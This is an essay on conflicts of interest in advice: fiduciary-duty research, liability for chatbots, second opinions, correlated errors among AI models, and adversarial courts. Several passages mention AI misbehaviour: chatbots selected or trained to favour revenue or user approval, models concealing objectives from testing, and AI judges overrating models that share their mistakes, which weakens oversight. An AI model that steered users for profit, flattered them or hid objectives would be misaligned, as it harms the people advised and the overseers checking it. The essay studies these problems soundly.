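To hold an adviser liable, a client has to notice the harm, prove it and think a claim worth the trouble. A patient with an unnecessary filling, for example, has no toothache to make her suspicious. Liability worked well in the 2011 credence-goods experiment, but there the software enforced it.

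### Whether the duty changes advice

Some of the advice that a fiduciary duty is meant to prevent is common. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. Some auditors presented portfolios with a fault that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others presented portfolios that ran against the advisers' interests, such as very cheap index funds, which copy a market index. The advisers encouraged clients to chase recent returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios.

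Brokers' pay also seems to affect which annuities they sell. A variable annuity is a retirement product that invests a saver's money in funds and can later pay an income. Insurers usually pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016, the US Department of Labor moved to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. The fall suggests that brokers and insurers expected the duty to matter, though other market changes may explain part of it.

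Bhattacharya and colleagues had a better comparison, because courts in only some states had ruled that brokers were fiduciaries. They obtained every deferred annuity contract that one large company sold between 2013 and 2015, then kept the 22,472 from counties along borders between states with and without such a ruling. Customers on the two sides of a border are likely to be similar, and the company offered the same products on both.

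The states might still have differed in some other way, so the researchers also looked at a second group of advisers, who were registered as investment advisers as well as brokers and so were fiduciaries in every state. A general difference between the states should have affected both groups.

The duty raised the yearly risk-adjusted return on the annuities that brokers sold by 0.25 percentage points. The average return was 2.8%. The increase is worth roughly $300 a year on a broker's average contract of about $119,000, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to nearly twice that amount. The second group's results hardly changed at the border. Brokers with the duty sold fewer variable annuities, and those they sold offered more and better-rated funds.

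The brokerage industry's main objection is that the duty makes business more expensive for good and bad firms alike and drives some of them out. The first part seems true. There were 16% fewer broker firms where the duty applied, and Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute most of the exits to higher fixed costs.

The researchers conclude that the duty changed what advisers recommended, in addition to closing some bad firms. If closures alone explained the better returns, some of the worst advice should have disappeared without better advice taking its place, but the researchers did find better advice appearing. In their simulations, a stricter duty kept improving advice but drove out more firms. This result depends on their economic model, and clients who can no longer find a broker would not benefit from the better advice.

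### Advisers who believe their own bad advice

A duty of loyalty can't do much about an adviser who already does for her client what she would do for herself. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) studied the personal investments of 3,276 advisers and about 488,000 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers were not fiduciaries, and they earned commissions on the funds they sold.

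The advisers put their own money into the same kind of expensive, actively managed funds that their clients held. Fund charges averaged 2.43% a year in the advisers' portfolios and 2.36% in their clients'. Both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have from comparable passive investments. Like many of their clients, the advisers traded too often and bought investments that had recently gone up.

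Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers hold bad funds to persuade clients that the funds are good. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless she showed it to them. Advisers with large portfolios, who had the most to lose, invested even more like their clients. Advisers who left the industry kept buying the same sort of funds, even though they no longer had clients to persuade.

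This finding is convenient for the financial industry, and Previtero received money from Canadian financial firms for the research. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why people with nothing to sell still buy expensive funds. The researchers don't claim that conflicts are harmless, and they note that advisers elsewhere may be different. The American border study suggests that some are, because a duty of loyalty would hardly have changed brokers' advice if they had all been sincere.

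Courts usually judge whether an adviser has met her duty of care by what competent members of her profession do, so she has a good defence for a sincere mistake if most of her colleagues make the same one.

Linnainmaa and colleagues also mention that a firm could profit by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in its expensive products. They don't think this happened at the two firms they studied, which barely screened their advisers. A company could easily do this with AI by comparing several versions of a chatbot and keeping whichever brought in the most money, without instructing it to favour anyone.

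### The law on automated advice

The US Labor Department has twice tried to extend fiduciary duty to more of the people who advise on retirement savings. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018, and two federal courts in Texas suspended its 2024 rule before it took effect. Investment advisers remain fiduciaries under federal law. Brokers are covered by Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC passed in June 2019. As Bhattacharya and colleagues describe it, the regulation forbids brokers to put their own interests above investors'. The border study used contracts that predate the regulation, so the gap it found between brokers with and without a fiduciary duty may since have narrowed.

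In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive software, including AI, that they use with investors. Disclosing the conflicts would not have been enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

An investment adviser still owes its usual duties when software gives the advice. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle SEC charges over an automated investment service. The service kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that clients would usually earn less because of the cash holdings, and Schwab did not tell them.

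No such duty applies to a general chatbot that someone asks about a tooth or a pension, but ordinary liability can. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay him several hundred dollars. He would have had a harder case if everything the chatbot told him had been true but it had steered him towards a more expensive ticket.

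### What liability would need from an AI adviser

Liability works only if someone can pay damages. A large AI company can, usually more easily than an individual professional such as a dentist. But anyone can download an open-weight model and put it on a website, and a user harmed by its advice may find nobody worth suing.

A court also has to find out what happened. This may be easier with an AI adviser than a human one, because the company can keep the exact words of every conversation, while a dentist has a few lines of notes and her memory. If a sponsor has paid for recommendations, the contract and the instructions to the model are the same kind of evidence as the newsletter's trading dates. No such document exists for a bias that nobody intended, so a client's lawyers would have to search the training and testing records, and perhaps rerun the old version of the model, if the company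 had kept it.

Courts would then need a standard to compare the advice with. Dentists have guidelines, and another dentist can testify about normal practice. It isn't clear whether a court should compare a chatbot with a competent dentist, other chatbots or a patient leaflet. If it chose other chatbots, a habit they all shared, such as agreeing with users too readily, would count as acceptable care. The chatbot may also have very little information about the person it is advising. The Canadian advisers had to fill in a form on each new client's income, wealth, financial knowledge and tolerance for risk, but a chatbot's user may write only one sentence.

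Finally, the penalty has to matter to whoever decides what advice to give. A broker could lose her licence, but as far as anyone knows, penalties don't matter to a model, so they have to influence its advice through the company. One judgment against the company could then improve the advice millions of people receive, whereas a judgment against a dentist mostly affects her own patients.

The company can only correct a bias it knows about, but if it were liable only for known biases, it would have a reason not to look for them. The approach in the newsletter case is better because the firm's belief in its own honesty was no defence. A company that must pay for harmful bias even if it didn't know about it has a reason to test, although testing may miss an objective that the model conceals.

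### Proposals for digital fiduciaries

The law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they collect. He reasoned that users depend on these companies, much as clients depend on lawyers, and can't see what the companies do with the data. His proposal was mainly about personal information, so it would not necessarily cover bad advice to someone whose data the company had handled properly.

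*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, sets out a procedure for designing a fiduciary AI system. The designer works out whom the system serves and what is in those people's interests, then builds it to serve those interests loyally and carefully. An auditor could check the system against the same steps. Identifying people's interests is the difficult step, because the man with the X-ray is asking for advice partly to find out what is in his interest.

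Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on how a chatbot presents itself. He argues that if a company designs a chatbot to seem like an attentive, knowledgeable adviser, users will rely on it as an adviser, and the chatbot should meet that standard. It would have to disclose a conflict of interest, avoid it or refuse to answer. For instance, a company that receives money from payday lenders would have to tell users who ask about business loans. The chatbot would also have to stop prolonging conversations when that was bad for the user, and challenge users who seemed to be making a mistake.

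One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools such as hammers. Erickson replies that hammers don't give advice, and that the duty could in any case fall on the companies that design and deploy chatbots. He answers the objection that meeting the duty would cost too much by saying that medical and law offices manage to do so. He is less sure how far a chatbot should overrule its user, for example by refusing to recommend a vape, and suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects anyone else.

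Erickson's paper is a short argument with no experiment, and two of his suggestions may not work well. He would let a chatbot disclose a conflict at the top of a message, but labels barely reduced the influence of the chatbot that sold books. He would also offer users conversations that disappear after a set time, which protects their privacy but could destroy evidence they would need to show the advice was disloyal.

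### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to Balkin's idea. The directors of a company like Facebook already owe a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. Facebook makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, so loyalty to users would often mean earning less. A doctor may be tempted to overtreat, but she can make a living without doing so. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could serve both users and shareholders when its whole business depended on the conflict between them. They also feared that a vague duty to users would take the place of stronger measures, such as changing how these companies make money.

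This objection can be partly answered. Directors don't breach their duty to shareholders by obeying the law, so if the law required a company to put its users first, its directors would have to run it within that limit. Investment firms also have shareholders, and they still owe a duty to their clients.

But a court would then have to decide how much of an advertising business is compatible with loyalty to users. A duty that allowed everything users had agreed to in the small print would change very little, while a strict duty might ban most of what the company did. The problem is much smaller for a paid chatbot without advertising, though its owner still profits when users keep subscribing.

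### Binding the company and binding the model

A law can bind the company that runs an AI adviser, but not the model itself. The developer can train or instruct the model to be loyal, but this is more like hiring a conscientious broker than putting her under a legal duty. It may work, and the model faces no penalty if it doesn't. In the experiments described earlier, instructions to be objective or fair were not enough.

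A duty on the company gives it a reason to fix such failures, but it may decide that paying a few claims is cheaper. It is more likely to decide this when each user loses little. Few people would sue over $300 a year, even if they noticed the loss, so a regulator or a group of users would probably have to bring the case.

The company could also be loyal and still give bad advice. Its staff might follow the same chatbot's advice about their own pensions, as the Canadian advisers followed their own advice for years.

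## Second opinions

The threat of a lawsuit does little to correct an adviser who sincerely believes her own bad advice, but another expert may notice the mistake. A patient who shows his X-ray to a second dentist doesn't need to know whether the first one was greedy, badly trained or afraid of complaints.

A second opinion can protect a dental patient in two ways. The second dentist may catch an unnecessary filling before it is done, or the first dentist may never recommend it because she expects the patient to ask someone else. This deterrence could do more good than catching unnecessary fillings, since it would also protect patients who never ask anyone else.

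A second dentist catches fewer of the first dentist's mistakes if she tends to make the same ones. The dentist described earlier recommends fillings to all 30 patients who need one and to 20 of the 70 who don't, so a patient with her recommendation has a 60% chance of needing the filling. Suppose a second dentist recommends just as many unnecessary fillings but picks those patients independently. She will confirm all 30 necessary fillings and about 6 of the 20 unnecessary ones, so a patient with both recommendations has an 83% chance of needing the filling (30 out of 36). If both dentists learned the same outdated rule and pick the same patients, the second will confirm all 50 recommendations, and the chance stays at 60%.

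Deterrence is harder to rely on. The economists Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky argued in 2003 that it weakens when a careful diagnosis takes effort and the client can't observe whether the expert made that effort. If all dentists were careful and therefore agreed, patients would have no reason to pay for a second opinion. But once patients stop seeking second opinions, a dentist can save half an hour by guessing without being found out. We should therefore expect some carelessness even where every patient is free to consult another dentist.

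### Laboratory markets and repair shops

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) describes a laboratory market in which experts both diagnosed and treated clients. Overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion. When searching was made cheaper, clients sought more second opinions, but overtreatment did not fall any further. The savings on unnecessary treatment exceeded what clients spent on searching only when search costs were low.

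Second opinions did not help customers in a field experiment with real repair shops. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, had seven students take desktop computers to 103 shops in four German cities. The computers were in perfect condition except for two memory modules the researchers had damaged. A competent technician should have found the fault within ten minutes. Some students said only that they had bought the computer used and it would not start. Others added that another shop had already diagnosed a hardware problem, and some of these said the other shop had called the problem irreparable, which was wrong.

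| What the customer said about another shop | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | €189 |
| It found a hardware problem | 68% | €212 |
| It found an irreparable hardware problem | 79% | €242 |

Overall, customers who mentioned another shop paid about 20% more. This price difference probably isn't due to chance, at least for customers who repeated the wrong diagnosis, but the differences in repair rates could be.

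The shops in this experiment were giving the second opinion, so they had little reason to expect that anyone would check their work. Bindra and colleagues suggest that a customer on his second visit looks ready to accept whatever he hears, and that one who repeats a wrong diagnosis also looks inexperienced. Telling an expert that another opinion is still to come might deter him more, but it made no significant difference in the Swiss dentist study. Deterrence also can't fix incompetence, which Bindra and colleagues blame for most of the failed repairs.

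### When advisers know about the second opinion

The possibility of a second opinion can make the first one worse. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, tested this in four experiments with the grid of dots they had used to study disclosure. The first adviser had a conflict of interest because they earned most if the client overestimated the number of filled dots by at least 100. The second had no conflict and earned a reward only if the client was accurate. In the first three experiments, the first adviser knew the exact number, so any exaggeration was deliberate.

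| Second opinion | First adviser's average overstatement (dots) | Clients who got the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| None | 120 | 29% |
| Free, but the first adviser didn't know about it | 92 | 47% |
| Free, and the first adviser knew | 173 | 49% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| None | 112 | 22% |
| Client could buy one for $2 | 173 | 40% |
| Free | 183 | 44% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
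| Well informed, 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
| Well informed, $3 | 115 | 46% |
| Poorly informed, 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| Poorly informed, $3 | 157 | 9% |
| **Experiment 4** | | |
| None, one round only | 46 | 23% |
| Free, one round only | 70 | 47% |
| None, more rounds possible | 37 | 21% |
| Free, more rounds possible | 31 | 36% |

In the first experiment, 79% of the advisers who knew about the second opinion gave inflated advice, compared with 51% of the others. Those who knew also admitted more readily that they were trying to maximise their own pay. In the second experiment, advisers whose clients would get a free second opinion thought exaggeration less unethical. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that a client who can check the advice seems less trusting, so the adviser feels less obliged to be generous and treats the encounter as business. This is similar to the moral licence advisers can feel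 after disclosing a conflict of interest.

When the second opinion was optional, advisers exaggerated about as much, without yet knowing whether the client would buy it. The option can therefore harm clients who don't use it. In the second experiment, 71% of clients bought the second opinion, and 48% of them got the answer right, compared with 20% of those who didn't buy it. But the buyers earned no more overall, because the opinion cost $2 and a correct answer paid only $5. Clients who trusted the first adviser were less likely to buy a second opinion, but how much that adviser had exaggerated had no detectable effect on whether they bought one.

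The third experiment varied the quality and price of the second opinion. A well-informed second adviser knew the exact number of dots, while a poorly informed one saw the grid for only ten seconds. First advisers exaggerated least when the second adviser was both well informed and cheap, probably because they feared exposure. Every client in this experiment could buy a second opinion, so there was no unchecked group for direct comparison. However, first advisers overstated by an average of 70 dots, well below the 112 and 120 of the lone advisers in the first two experiments.

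The third experiment also makes it unlikely that advisers were exaggerating to counteract the second opinion's influence. If they had been, they should have exaggerated most when the second opinion was good and easy to get, but they did the opposite. Clients who paid $3 for a poorly informed opinion were no more accurate than those who kept their money, and on average they ended up almost $3 worse off.

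In the fourth experiment, advisers had to count or estimate the dots themselves. Some learned that there might be more rounds and that their client could switch to another adviser. A second opinion did not noticeably change the advice these advisers gave, but it again made advice more biased when there was only one round. The difference between these two effects was just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that repeat business mattered is only suggestive.

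Second opinions still helped clients in all three experiments that compared having one with having none. The second adviser's honest estimate helped clients more than the first adviser's extra exaggeration hurt them. But these clients knew that the second adviser had no conflict, whereas a second dentist usually sells fillings too. Sah and Loewenstein mention a better arrangement for people selling a house, whose estate agent may want a low price for a quick sale. The sellers can pay a different agent a fixed fee to value the house. That agent won't be selling it and has much less reason to distort the figure.

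### Second opinions in medicine

From the 1970s, many American health insurers required patients to see a second doctor before certain non-emergency operations. Sah and Loewenstein's evidence that second opinions reduce unnecessary surgery includes a 1982 study by Martin and colleagues of a mandatory programme for Medicaid patients. Such a programme could work by catching bad recommendations or by making surgeons more cautious about recommending an operation.

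These effects are hard to measure. Counting the operations that second doctors advised against leaves out those that first surgeons no longer proposed and includes those that patients had anyway, perhaps a year later. When Lindsey and Newhouse published a critical review of the research in 1990, it was still unclear whether the programmes were worth their cost. Later programmes for back surgery have had mixed results. One insurer's surgery rate fell by 29%, while another's fell at first and then rose above its starting level, possibly because some patients had only postponed their operations.

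Patients also seek second opinions on their own initiative. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of this practice. In the studies that compared diagnoses, second doctors confirmed 50 to 57% of the first doctors' diagnoses and changed 13 to 15%. Most of the rest became clearer or more detailed, or stayed unresolved. Doctors disagreed more about treatment. In one study of lung cancer patients, second opinions changed 9% of diagnoses but 37% of treatment recommendations.

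Rates like these don't apply to patients in general, because people tend to seek a second opinion when they doubt the first or have a problem that is hard to diagnose. Those who do are also more often well educated, well off and living in cities, so the patients least able to judge a doctor's advice may be the least likely to get a second opinion.

None of the 33 studies had a control group of patients without a second opinion, and none measured cost-effectiveness or looked for unintended harm. The studies did show that patients liked second opinions. In an Israeli survey, 91% preferred the second opinion to the first. But in a study of neurology patients, satisfaction had fallen back to its earlier level after two years.

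Patients may also keep asking until they hear what they want. In one eye clinic, 41% of patients seeking a second opinion came because their first doctor had said that no treatment was possible or that their outlook was poor. Some of those doctors were surely wrong. But if a patient keeps consulting surgeons until one offers to operate, each extra opinion makes an unnecessary operation more likely.

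### What disagreement can show

When a second doctor changes a diagnosis, the change may correct a mistake or introduce one. Suppose half of all patients with a certain mark on their X-rays need a filling, and two dentists are each right 80% of the time, independently. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, the patient can be 94% confident in their answer. In the other 32% of cases they disagree, and each is equally likely to be right, so the patient's confidence falls from 80% after the first dentist back to 50%.

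The second opinion was still worth the money, because the patient now knows that the case is doubtful and might decide to wait a few months and have another X-ray. To settle the matter, he needs evidence beyond which opinion is more recent or which he prefers. This could be a reason to think one dentist is more skilled or less conflicted, a third opinion, or a chance to hear the two dentists answer each other's arguments, as opposing experts do in court. When doctors disagree about a treatment, both may be giving reasonable advice but weighing the risks differently.

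### How many opinions three advisers are worth

Agreement is convincing only if the advisers could easily have disagreed. Error correlation measures how much two advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if their errors are identical.

Suppose n advisers each estimate a number, such as the value of a house, and the client takes the average. If the variance of each adviser's error is v, the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. If every pair of advisers has an error correlation of r, the variance is larger, at v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Dividing v by this gives the number of independent advisers who would be equally useful:

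effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 3/1.4, or about 2.1 independent advisers. If the correlation is 0.77, they count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more advisers soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.77, a thousand advisers count as about 1.3 independent ones.

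The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from one question to the next. If every estate agent in town overstates prices by 10%, averaging their valuations does not remove the 10%, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Getting a second opinion from another chatbot takes seconds and is often free. The 0.77 in the example comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested how independent such opinions are. Spiro asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The first two models date from 2024 and are now old. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was almost the same without the questions whose answers the models had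 probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that shared bias.

Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from other research and the comparison may be unfair. Some of the correlation comes from the questions themselves, because any two sensible forecasters of uncertain events will share some error. For example, if two people each give a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a coin, their errors will be identical, although neither has copied the other or reasoned badly.

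Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with two large public sets of results. In one set, of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024.

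The same problem affects a model that marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, again mostly from 2024. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers knew the right answers, the Llama model got 51% correct and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

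More recent models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, all released in the year or so before the study appeared in October 2026. The middle of the ranking included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM 4.6, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. The rest were mostly older or smaller models, several of them from 2024: WizardLM-2, Nemotron 49B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Nova Lite and Command R.

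On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is too strong. The 15 models were right 75% of the time on average, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a random model. The weaker models may have made the vote less accurate, and a vote among the best four might have done better. Some of the shared errors came from the test, because a few questions depended on a document the models hadn't received and one contained a mistake. Even so, the same legal advice from several chatbots should reassure a user much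 less than the same advice from several lawyers who had worked separately.

These tests measure shared ignorance but not shared motives. A second chatbot may work quite well when the conflict of interest comes from a company's instructions. If a travel website has told its chatbot to favour three airlines, a company with no such deal has no reason to make its own chatbot favour them. That company could still have other sponsors, so a chatbot whose owner sells neither flights nor advertising is a better choice.

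A second chatbot is less useful against a bias that comes from training. If two companies both train their models on users' approval, both models may tell a patient who is afraid of the drill that he can put off treatment. He will also probably describe his tooth to both in the same way, so if he leaves out something important, neither will have that information. Asking the same model twice is even less useful. If the answers differ, that can reveal that the model is unsure, but both answers come from the same training, and any hidden objective would affect both.

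It is also unclear whether a second opinion would deter an AI adviser from giving bad advice. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers seem to have become more honest when they feared exposure or the loss of future business. Those risks may not influence a model. Researchers could test this easily by telling a model, in only some conversations, that an independent expert will check its answer. If the model then gave better advice, it might just be following a hint to be careful, so researchers would also need to vary how good the checker was.

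### Asking a human expert

A dentist can give a more independent opinion on a chatbot's advice than another chatbot. She can examine the tooth, take a new X-ray and ask about symptoms the patient didn't think to mention. In Spiro's study, the combined forecasts of Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models', with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. However, the users could follow the news, while the models could not look anything up.

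Human and AI errors are not fully independent either, because models learn from what people write. Spiro compared the average biases of the models and the Metaculus users in five subject areas, such as technology and health. On questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two groups' biases were strongly correlated (0.87). Five areas are too few to be sure of this, but it would make sense if the models had picked up common human mistakes.

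Second opinions will become less independent still if the human experts consult the same models. If a chatbot's and a dentist's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the two together count as about 1.7 independent opinions. If the dentist consults the same chatbot and the correlation rises to 0.8, they count as about 1.1, and the patient has paid for almost no new information. He may also feel more confident than before, because a human professional has agreed with the chatbot.

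Spiro looked for signs of this among Metaculus users, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The users' forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than he would expect if they were moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence that people stay independent, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters. The predictions also came from later models than the users could have consulted in early 2023.

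An expert who sees a chatbot's answer before forming her own view may start from it and adjust too little, as clients do with a biased adviser's figure. She may also agree because she fears that contradicting it might hurt her reputation, like the analyst who repeats a colleague's forecast. A patient can avoid both problems by asking for his dentist's opinion before mentioning the chatbot's, but he can't easily tell whether she has consulted a chatbot herself.

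## Rival experts in court

In American courts, each side usually hires its own experts, who aren't expected to want the same result, and each expert can explain what the other got wrong. Disclosure and bans on commissions try to correct for an adviser's bias or remove it, while adversarial procedure makes use of it. When one side wants to hide a fact that hurts its case, the other side has a reason to find it.

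Suppose a patient sues his dentist over ten fillings he says he didn't need. The dentist's expert searches the old X-rays for decay, and the patient's expert searches them for healthy teeth. The judge can't read an X-ray, but he hears from two people who can, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

### When silence gives the answer away

A judge can sometimes get the truth from one interested party alone. In the cheap-talk model, the dentist could say anything because nobody could check it. In a "game of persuasion", she can hold back her X-rays but can't forge them. Paul Milgrom introduced these games in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), with examples such as a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer.

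Suppose the X-rays would prove how many of the ten fillings were necessary, and the judge starts out thinking that every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The dentist wants him to believe the number is high. If he assumes the average, 5, when a dentist shows him nothing, then any dentist whose X-rays justify 6 or more fillings will produce them. Once the judge realises this, he concludes that a silent dentist has at most 5, and he lowers his guess to 2.5. Dentists with 3, 4 or 5 now produce their X-rays too. His guess about the silent ones falls to 1, then to 0.5, and finally to 0. Economists call this unravelling. Only a dentist with no necessary fillings has nothing to gain by showing her X-rays, so the judge can infer from a dentist's silence that none of the fillings were necessary.

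*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) concludes that a judge like this may not need a second party. But he must know that the X-rays exist, know which way the dentist would like to mislead him, and be sceptical enough to assume the worst about anything she withholds.

Unravelling also stops early if the dentist may have a good excuse for staying silent. Suppose one dentist in five really has lost her X-rays, and the judge can't tell whether a silent dentist has lost hers or is hiding them. His best guess is then that about 2.9 of a silent dentist's fillings were necessary, so dentists with 0, 1 or 2 necessary fillings keep quiet and get credit for more than they did. The judge underestimates the dentists who really lost their X-rays, since on average 5 of their fillings were necessary.

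An opponent makes the judge's job much easier. Suppose the patient has copies of the same X-rays. The patient gains by showing the judge another healthy tooth if his estimate is too high, and the dentist gains by showing him another cavity if it is too low. The judge can believe whatever the two sides prove, without working out anyone's strategy.

This depends on the two sides wanting opposite things. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge to reach the right decision, but that it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, two dentists who both sell fillings compete for the same patient, but neither wants to show him that brushing would be enough.

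It also depends on both sides having access to the evidence. If only the dentist has the X-rays, the patient can't correct anything, which is why American courts make each side hand over relevant documents before the trial. Evidence also costs money to prepare. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, a party may disclose less because it expects others to inform the judge. The judge can then be worse off with more parties than with fewer.

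### Two advocates or one investigator

A court could instead appoint one neutral person to look for evidence on both sides. This is closer to the inquisitorial procedure of much of continental Europe, where the judge directs the inquiry. Appointing a neutral investigator avoids paying people to hide evidence, but Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that such a person is harder to motivate.

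To see why, suppose there are two possible searches, one for evidence favouring the dentist and one for evidence favouring the patient. Each takes $600 worth of work and succeeds 30% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one side, the court rules for that side. Otherwise it splits the difference. The court can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can pay only according to the decision.

A single investigator who gets a bonus for a clear ruling has a 30% chance of earning it if she looks for evidence supporting one side. If she looks for evidence on both sides, her chance rises only to 42%, because a second discovery would cancel out the first. The second search adds just 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be $5,000 to make that search worth $600 of her time. On average, the court pays her $2,100 for $1,200 of work.

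Now suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each one only if her side wins. An advocate has a 21% chance of winning if she searches for evidence and no chance if she doesn't, so a bonus of about $2,860 is enough to make searching worthwhile. Together the two cost the court $1,200 on average, and neither has to look for evidence that would ruin her own case.

The argument relies on pay being tied to the court's decision. If the court could pay for each piece of evidence instead, it would have less trouble motivating a neutral investigator. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of work, allows payment for the information itself and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. The drawback of using partisans is that an advocate who finds evidence against her own side will keep it to herself, so the court will learn of it only if the other side finds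 it too.

A 1973 experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker fits the prediction about effort. Law students acted as lawyers and bought facts about a case. When the first facts went against one side, students representing that side kept looking for longer than students working as neutral investigators. But the court then heard a more even mixture of facts than the case contained, so harder searching by the weaker side can make a bad case look close.

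In a 1998 article on arbitration, Hyun Song Shin compared adversarial procedure with one in which the arbitrator makes his own inquiries. He found that adversarial procedure led to better decisions even when the arbitrator's own inquiries left him as well informed, on average, as the parties. The advantage came from the burden of proof. An arbitrator can count silence against whichever side ought to have the evidence, but he can't draw that inference against either side when his own search finds nothing.

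In the dentist's case, suppose she and the patient are equally likely to be in the right. If she is, there is an 80% chance that she has records to prove it. If he is, there is only a 20% chance that he can prove it. A judge who rules against the dentist whenever neither side proves anything will be right 90% of the time. A neutral investigator who finds the proof half the time and otherwise guesses will be right 75% of the time. The judge does better only because he knows who should have had the records. If each side had a 50% chance of having proof, he would do no better than the investigator. Even with the original odds, one in five dentists who are in the right will lose under the judge's rule.

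### Experts who lean towards whoever hired them

All this theory treats evidence as something a party either shows or hides, such as an X-ray. But much of what experts tell courts is judgement, and the side that hires an expert can influence her judgement without asking her to lie.

It is hard to tell from real cases whether being paid by one side changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already favour their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. If the prosecution's psychologist thinks an offender is dangerous and the defence's psychologist doesn't, they may have disagreed before anyone paid them.

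In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored the same four files, using two well-researched instruments for judging how dangerous an offender is. The files came from real past cases, according to the website Big Think.

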